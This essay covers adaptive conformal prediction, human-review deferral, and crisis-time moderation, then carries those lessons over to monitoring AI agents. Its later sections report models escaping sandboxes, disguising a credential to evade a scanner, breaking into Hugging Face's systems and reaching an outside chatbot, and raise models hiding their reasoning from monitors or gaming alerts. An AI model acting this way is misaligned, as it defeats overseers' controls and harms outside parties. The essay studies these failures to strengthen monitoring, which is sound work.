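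Let $\alpha$ be the error rate the platform wants, here 10%, and $\alpha_t$ the error level it uses when building the set for post $t$. After the true label arrives, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine successes, so the level settles when 10% of sets are wrong. With a larger step, the level adapts faster but fluctuates more.

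They tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, including during the 2008 financial crisis, and of county vote totals in the 2020 US election. They ordered the election's roughly 3,000 counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results come in. A fixed method fell well short of 90% whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90% throughout.

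The method comes with a guarantee that holds for any data, however it changes. After $T$ outcomes, the average error differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With these settings, that is $181/T$. After 10,000 outcomes, the average error is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%. After 1,000 outcomes, which is a full day of audits in the invented example, it could still be as high as 28%.

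This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, because once the level falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't be wrong. For a platform, that means sending every post to reviewers. In the invented surge, there are five million posts a day and reviewers can check only 15,000, so the guarantee would fail for lack of staff exactly when the classifier was at its worst.

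The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. If the rate is 9% on 29 days and 40% on the day of an attack, the monthly average is about 10% and the guarantee is still met. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also reports the worst stretch of 100 or 250 outcomes, and a platform could do the same. The guarantee does not cover each language separately either, so a platform could meet the target by being too cautious in English and careless in Amharic.

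Gibbs and Candès assume that each outcome arrives before the next decision, which can't be guaranteed in moderation. El Halabi and Brandt study a version for late outcomes that in effect runs a separate sequence of updates for each step of the delay. Its bound widens in proportion to the delay, so if labels arrive 1,000 outcomes late, the bound is 1,000 times as wide. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a tighter bound for a system that keeps a single threshold and adjusts it whenever an outcome arrives. In this bound the delay is added instead of multiplied, and with comparable settings the result is about $1{,}200/T$ rather than $181{,}000/T$.

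Late labels do more damage in the short run, because nothing corrects the system until the first labels from the new period arrive. In the invented surge, a post from the end of the first day waits 11 days for review. By then the surge is over, and labels revealing many old errors would make the system more cautious just as things return to normal. El Halabi and Brandt argue that a delay should be judged against how long conditions last. Labels three days late are still useful for slang that lasts for months, but not for a rumour gone by the next morning.

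Some labels never arrive, because a platform can follow up only a limited number of cases at once. Wang and Simeone's main contribution is a method that chooses at random which cases to follow and gives each outcome that arrives extra weight to make up for the cases it didn't follow, much as Pinterest reweights its sample. The number of cases it must follow at once grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Their experiments cover medical images, question answering and wireless networks, but not moderation.

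### When to hand a post to a reviewer

The methods so far treat a reviewer's label as the truth, but reviewers make mistakes too, and probably more of them in a long crisis. Learning to defer is a family of methods that accounts for this by sending an item to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Suppose the classifier's verdict on a post has an 88% chance of being right. A reviewer who gets 95% of such posts right should decide, unless their accuracy has fallen to 80% by the end of a long shift. A doubtful post in a dialect the reviewer doesn't speak might also be better left to the classifier.

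Most work on the subject assumes that a reviewer's accuracy never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop that assumption. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. Their rule for item $x$ at time $t$ is to defer when

$$P_t(\text{reviewer is right}\mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k} P(y=k\mid x)$$

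where the right-hand side is the classifier's confidence in its likeliest label $k$. Only the left-hand side depends on time. To estimate it, they add a recurrent neural network, a model that carries a memory from one item to the next. At each step it receives the new item and whether the reviewer's last checked decision was correct. In use, the system learns this only for items it has sent to the reviewer.

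The hate-speech test used 24,783 English tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and arranged in blocks of ten. Mou and colleagues had no record of a real moderator's accuracy over time, so they invented three reviewers. The first reviewer's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 55% over each block. The second warms up and then tires, and the third starts at 65% and improves with practice. The classifier alone was right about 88% of the time, so each reviewer was more accurate than the classifier for part of the block and less accurate for the rest.

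A standard system that ignored time was 90.7% accurate with the declining reviewer, 91.1% with the one who warms up and then tires, and 93.0% with the one who improves. The new method raised these figures by 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 percentage points. With the declining reviewer, it removed about one error in seven without requiring extra staff.

Most of that gain may disappear in a crisis. The simulated reviewers followed the same curve in training and testing, so the system could learn in advance when each would tire. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each of the ten positions and no information about the reviewer's past decisions, achieved gains of 0.92, 1.22 and 0.40 points. In a companion test on photographs, withholding all feedback about the reviewer reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it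 still added at most 0.58 points in the reported results. A platform would face such a drop when a war brings material its reviewers have never seen.

The photograph test is some evidence that the method works with real people. When Mou and colleagues replayed three real annotators' answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. But they chose those annotators because their accuracy changed a lot. The simulated hate-speech reviewers were also equally likely to be right about an obvious slur and an ambiguous joke, which real moderators surely aren't. Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with real moderators before any high-stakes use.

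They also assume that the task stays fixed, so the same post always has the same chance of breaking the rule. This is reasonable for X-rays over a working week. In a war, however, the classifier's 88% confidence may be out of date, and a system that tracks the reviewer's fatigue but treats the classifier's confidence as accurate could hand decisions to the less reliable of the two.

Reviewers' limited capacity is a further problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a standard system would send every item to the best decision-maker, however long the queue. When reviewers can handle only 8% of flagged posts, a platform needs to know which decisions they would improve most, not just which ones they would improve slightly.

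Selective sampling can also keep such a system from detecting the classifier's errors, because it gets no labels for the posts it leaves to the classifier. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses this by assuming, for each level of the model's confidence, the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far plausibly supports. Posts at poorly tested confidence levels therefore go to people more often until enough labels have come in. The method also weighs each referral against the length of the queue. The same problem can arise with reviewers, since a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues note this and suggest sending an occasional item to check.

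Other recent work allows more things to change at once. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates experts who come and go and whose accuracy can drift from perfect to no better than guessing. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) also lets the task change, and its method uses each consultation to update its estimates for experts it didn't consult. That would suit a platform that is moving reviewers between languages during a war, but the method forecasts time series, where the true value eventually becomes known, whereas the "true" label for a disputed post is usually another reviewer's opinion.

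## What carries over to the monitoring of AI systems

Companies that build AI systems also rely on classifiers backed by a small number of human reviewers, and sudden changes can catch them unprepared too. Unlike a societal shock, such a change may come from the company's own model, which the company can switch off.

### Misuse classifiers and agent monitors

A misuse classifier checks requests to a model and the model's answers, and blocks things like help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. After releasing a model, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in such misuse, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These investigations can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier that checks one request at a time can't do.

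An agent monitor checks the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, such as by running code or using websites, sometimes for days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

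Human review is the last stage of monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams reviewed alerts about its internal coding agents, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By contrast, platforms usually leave doubtful posts up while they wait for review. If OpenAI's teams follow the rule, an overload of alerts should lead to needless pauses rather than missed harm.

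Sometimes the reviewer is the person who gave the agent its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, but they also want the work finished, so they may approve too readily.

### More users, stronger models and more attackers

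OpenAI had a sudden influx of users in March 2025, after it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that a million people had joined in an hour. A few days earlier, he had announced limits on image requests because the company was short of computing power, and had admitted that it was refusing some images it should have allowed. The new feature may have caused those refusals regardless of the number of users. But when more people use a system, the number of wrongful refusals rises even if the false positive rate stays the same.

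Heavier use also increases the computing power needed for monitoring, just when computing power is scarce. OpenAI estimates that monitoring AI agents requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A company might therefore be tempted to cut back on checks, as Facebook did when it stopped drawing random samples in 2020.

A model's new abilities can change what the same request achieves. If someone asks for help finding security flaws in a hospital's server, a weak model gives general advice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Wrongly granting the request could now lead to a break-in. This is similar to concept drift, except that the company causes the change and can prepare for it.

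Under Elkan's rule, if a missed case of misuse is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a classifier should block requests that are more than 10% likely to be misuse. If the new model makes a miss ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 1%. But wrongful refusals may also do more harm, because a stronger model is more useful to the hospital's own security staff, and that would offset some of the fall. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by offering stronger abilities only to vetted users, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and one for life scientists called Rosalind. Misuse should be rarer among these users, so a classifier can refuse them less often.

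New abilities can also get past an agent monitor. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a model built to work for long periods often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

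OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. Facebook had a similar problem with the Stop the Steal groups, where most individual posts broke no rule.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can avoid the developer's classifiers. Requests made through resold access still go through those classifiers, but if the developer closes the account, the attacker may buy access to another.

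The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but of the same kind. Phishing methods also stayed much the same in spring 2020, while the number of victims doubled. If misuse on a developer's own service follows this pattern, extra review capacity may help more than retraining the classifier.

### What laboratories publish about alerts

OpenAI has reported that by March 2026 its monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and none at the highest severity in real use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). LLMBase adds that many alerts came from deliberate tests.

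If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. Even if every one of these alerts was a mistake, the false positive rate for moderate alerts was no more than about 0.005%. The figure does not measure recall, because a monitor that missed most misbehaviour would also raise few alerts. It is also a poor guide to the workload since August, when OpenAI began requiring monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools.

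OpenAI's July and August accounts don't give a false positive rate or the number of reviewers. The company says its first monitor for long-running agents was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how many there were. Without the numbers of daily alerts and staff, outsiders can't calculate how close the teams are to capacity. The company put the computing overhead of monitoring at 20%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors.

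Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of the company's misuse classifier, designed to block weapons-related requests, raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Suppose that ten in every million requests are dangerous, an invented rate, and that the classifier catches all of them. If nearly all the extra refusals are mistakes, it also blocks about 3,800 harmless requests per million, or 380 for each dangerous one. Later classifiers may make fewer mistakes.

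OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Like Oversight Board decisions, the reports don't show how often such failures happen.

### Random audits when misuse is rare

Random audits work on a platform because violations are common enough to turn up in a modest sample. If one conversation in a million seeks serious help with a weapon, the chance that a sample of $n$ conversations contains none is

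$$(1-10^{-6})^n$$

which falls to 5% only when $n$ is about three million. A developer therefore can't measure recall this way. A language model could label that many conversations, but if it had a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it would produce about 1,000 mistakes for every real case.

Random sampling can still measure harm to ordinary users. Reviewers could label a few hundred blocked requests each week and see whether the share of harmless ones rises during an influx. Reading these requests raises a privacy problem that social media platforms mostly avoid, since people expect a conversation with a chatbot to be more private than a public post.

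Developers have to supply misuse themselves to find out what their classifiers miss. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its classifiers. It has also built an automated system to do the same, and compared it with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the system met the company's goal of matching or exceeding all the bounty participants combined. For agents, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic.

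Planted tests measure recall only for attacks that someone has thought of. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But it had designed the safeguards after seeing such failures, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave again in every replay. The original failures were discovered in real use, so random audits of agents' sessions are worth keeping. These audits are easier to justify when the sessions belong to the company's own staff.

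### Who can change a safeguard, and for how long

Meta lowered its thresholds in 2023 without telling the public what would lead it to restore them. AI developers have written down some of their rules for larger decisions. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, includes conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies share.

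OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Work would stop unless someone could show it was safe to continue.

A committee is suited to decisions about releasing a model, but a wave of attacks may require a new threshold within the hour, so someone on duty needs the authority to change it. The old threshold should return after a fixed time unless a more senior person renews the new one. This automatic return makes sense for an influx or an attack campaign, which will probably pass. It would be a mistake when a model gains a new ability, because the ability will remain. The developer then has to work out a lasting threshold based on how much harm each kind of error now does.

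### Penalties and appeals

In 2020 YouTube mostly withheld strikes when no person had reviewed a removal. The argument for doing the same with misuse classifiers is stronger because their precision can be very low. In the example with 380 wrongful refusals for each correct one, a wrongful refusal usually does little harm, but automatically closing every account involved would punish hundreds of innocent people for each offender. A developer can keep blocking answers during a surge and have a person review each account before closing it.

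This leaves attackers free to rephrase a request until one version gets through. A short suspension or a temporary switch to a weaker model would slow them down, and the developer could easily undo either if it was a mistake.

Pausing an agent is also usually easy to undo, although stopping one halfway through moving a database could do damage. Training is much harder to reverse. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever the monitor raises an alert, the model may learn to avoid alerts while continuing the behaviour. OpenAI's account of its monitors treats this risk as a separate problem. In a crisis, when many alerts are unchecked, developers have even more reason to keep them out of training.

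People whose accounts an AI developer closes need to be able to appeal to a human as much as Facebook users do. A security researcher, for example, may have to explain why a request that looks like an attack was legitimate. The reviewer should also have more information than the classifier's score, which was all that Meta's systems used when they rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video. Successful appeals would be an even poorer measure of mistakes than on a social media platform, because someone who is refused can often reword the request or try another company's model instead of appealing. Vetting programmes help by letting researchers explain their work before a crisis, when reviewers have more time.

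### Weekends, holidays and the 35-second stop

Automated investigators can keep working when an office closes, so a lockdown would disrupt agent monitoring less than it disrupted content moderation. But people still have to make some of the decisions, and incidents also happen outside working hours.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. They did this through an internal service for software packages, which became unstable and stopped on July 4, a Saturday and a US holiday. OpenAI began responding to a security incident the next day. The holiday may not have contributed to the delay, but an emergency plan has to work on holidays too.

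On Sunday, September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Under the August rule, the teams should have paused it within 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false. If the rule covered this alert, it failed even though someone was available on a Sunday.

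OpenAI now automatically stops a job when its monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For other cases, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a model even if the researcher hasn't built a stop function into their own program. If most of the two and a half hours in September went on deciding what to do, a faster way to stop the model would not have helped much.

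Control Room is also designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. A platform could hardly do the same, because blocking every new post whenever its reviewers were absent would shut down the service.

### Pausing a model

Developers have also stopped work for much longer while they improved their safeguards. OpenAI described its pauses in several documents, including *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

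| 2026 | Company | What it paused or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late July | OpenAI | Staff access to its long-running model | Behaviour that earlier tests had missed |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
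| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The agent that reached an outside chatbot |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters that need to improve first |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

An AI developer that delays a release can test its classifiers against the new ability before the public has it. Meta had no such option when the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023. It could restrict features on its platforms, but people would have kept filming the war.

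Most of these pauses happened before release, so the developer bore much of the burden. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After release, a pause also takes the model away from legitimate users. If OpenAI withdrew Astra during a wave of attacks, hospital security staff would lose access to it while attackers would still have their open models.

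A pause by one company also has a limited effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but says they don't go far enough. The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A six-week pause could still give a monitoring team time to retrain a classifier or finish an audit.

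### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A crisis causes a distribution shift for a platform's classifiers because people behave differently. AI monitors go through a similar shift every few months, when the developer replaces the model being monitored. The developer knows the date, as a platform does with an election, so it can test the monitor on the new model beforehand. But a classifier that reads one model's internal activity usually needs retraining for the next, and the labels from past alerts show only how older models misbehaved.

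Newer models may also be harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at Anthropic that monitors will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because the model may do more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

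Developers can instead inspect the model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

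OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If those models miss the same kinds of problems, adding another stage of automated review may help as little as repeated human review did with the Brazilian general's video.

A fall in alerts after a new release could therefore mean that the new model behaves better than the old one, or that it writes down less of what it is doing. Running the same planted tests on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, provided the new model doesn't recognise the tests and behave differently in them.
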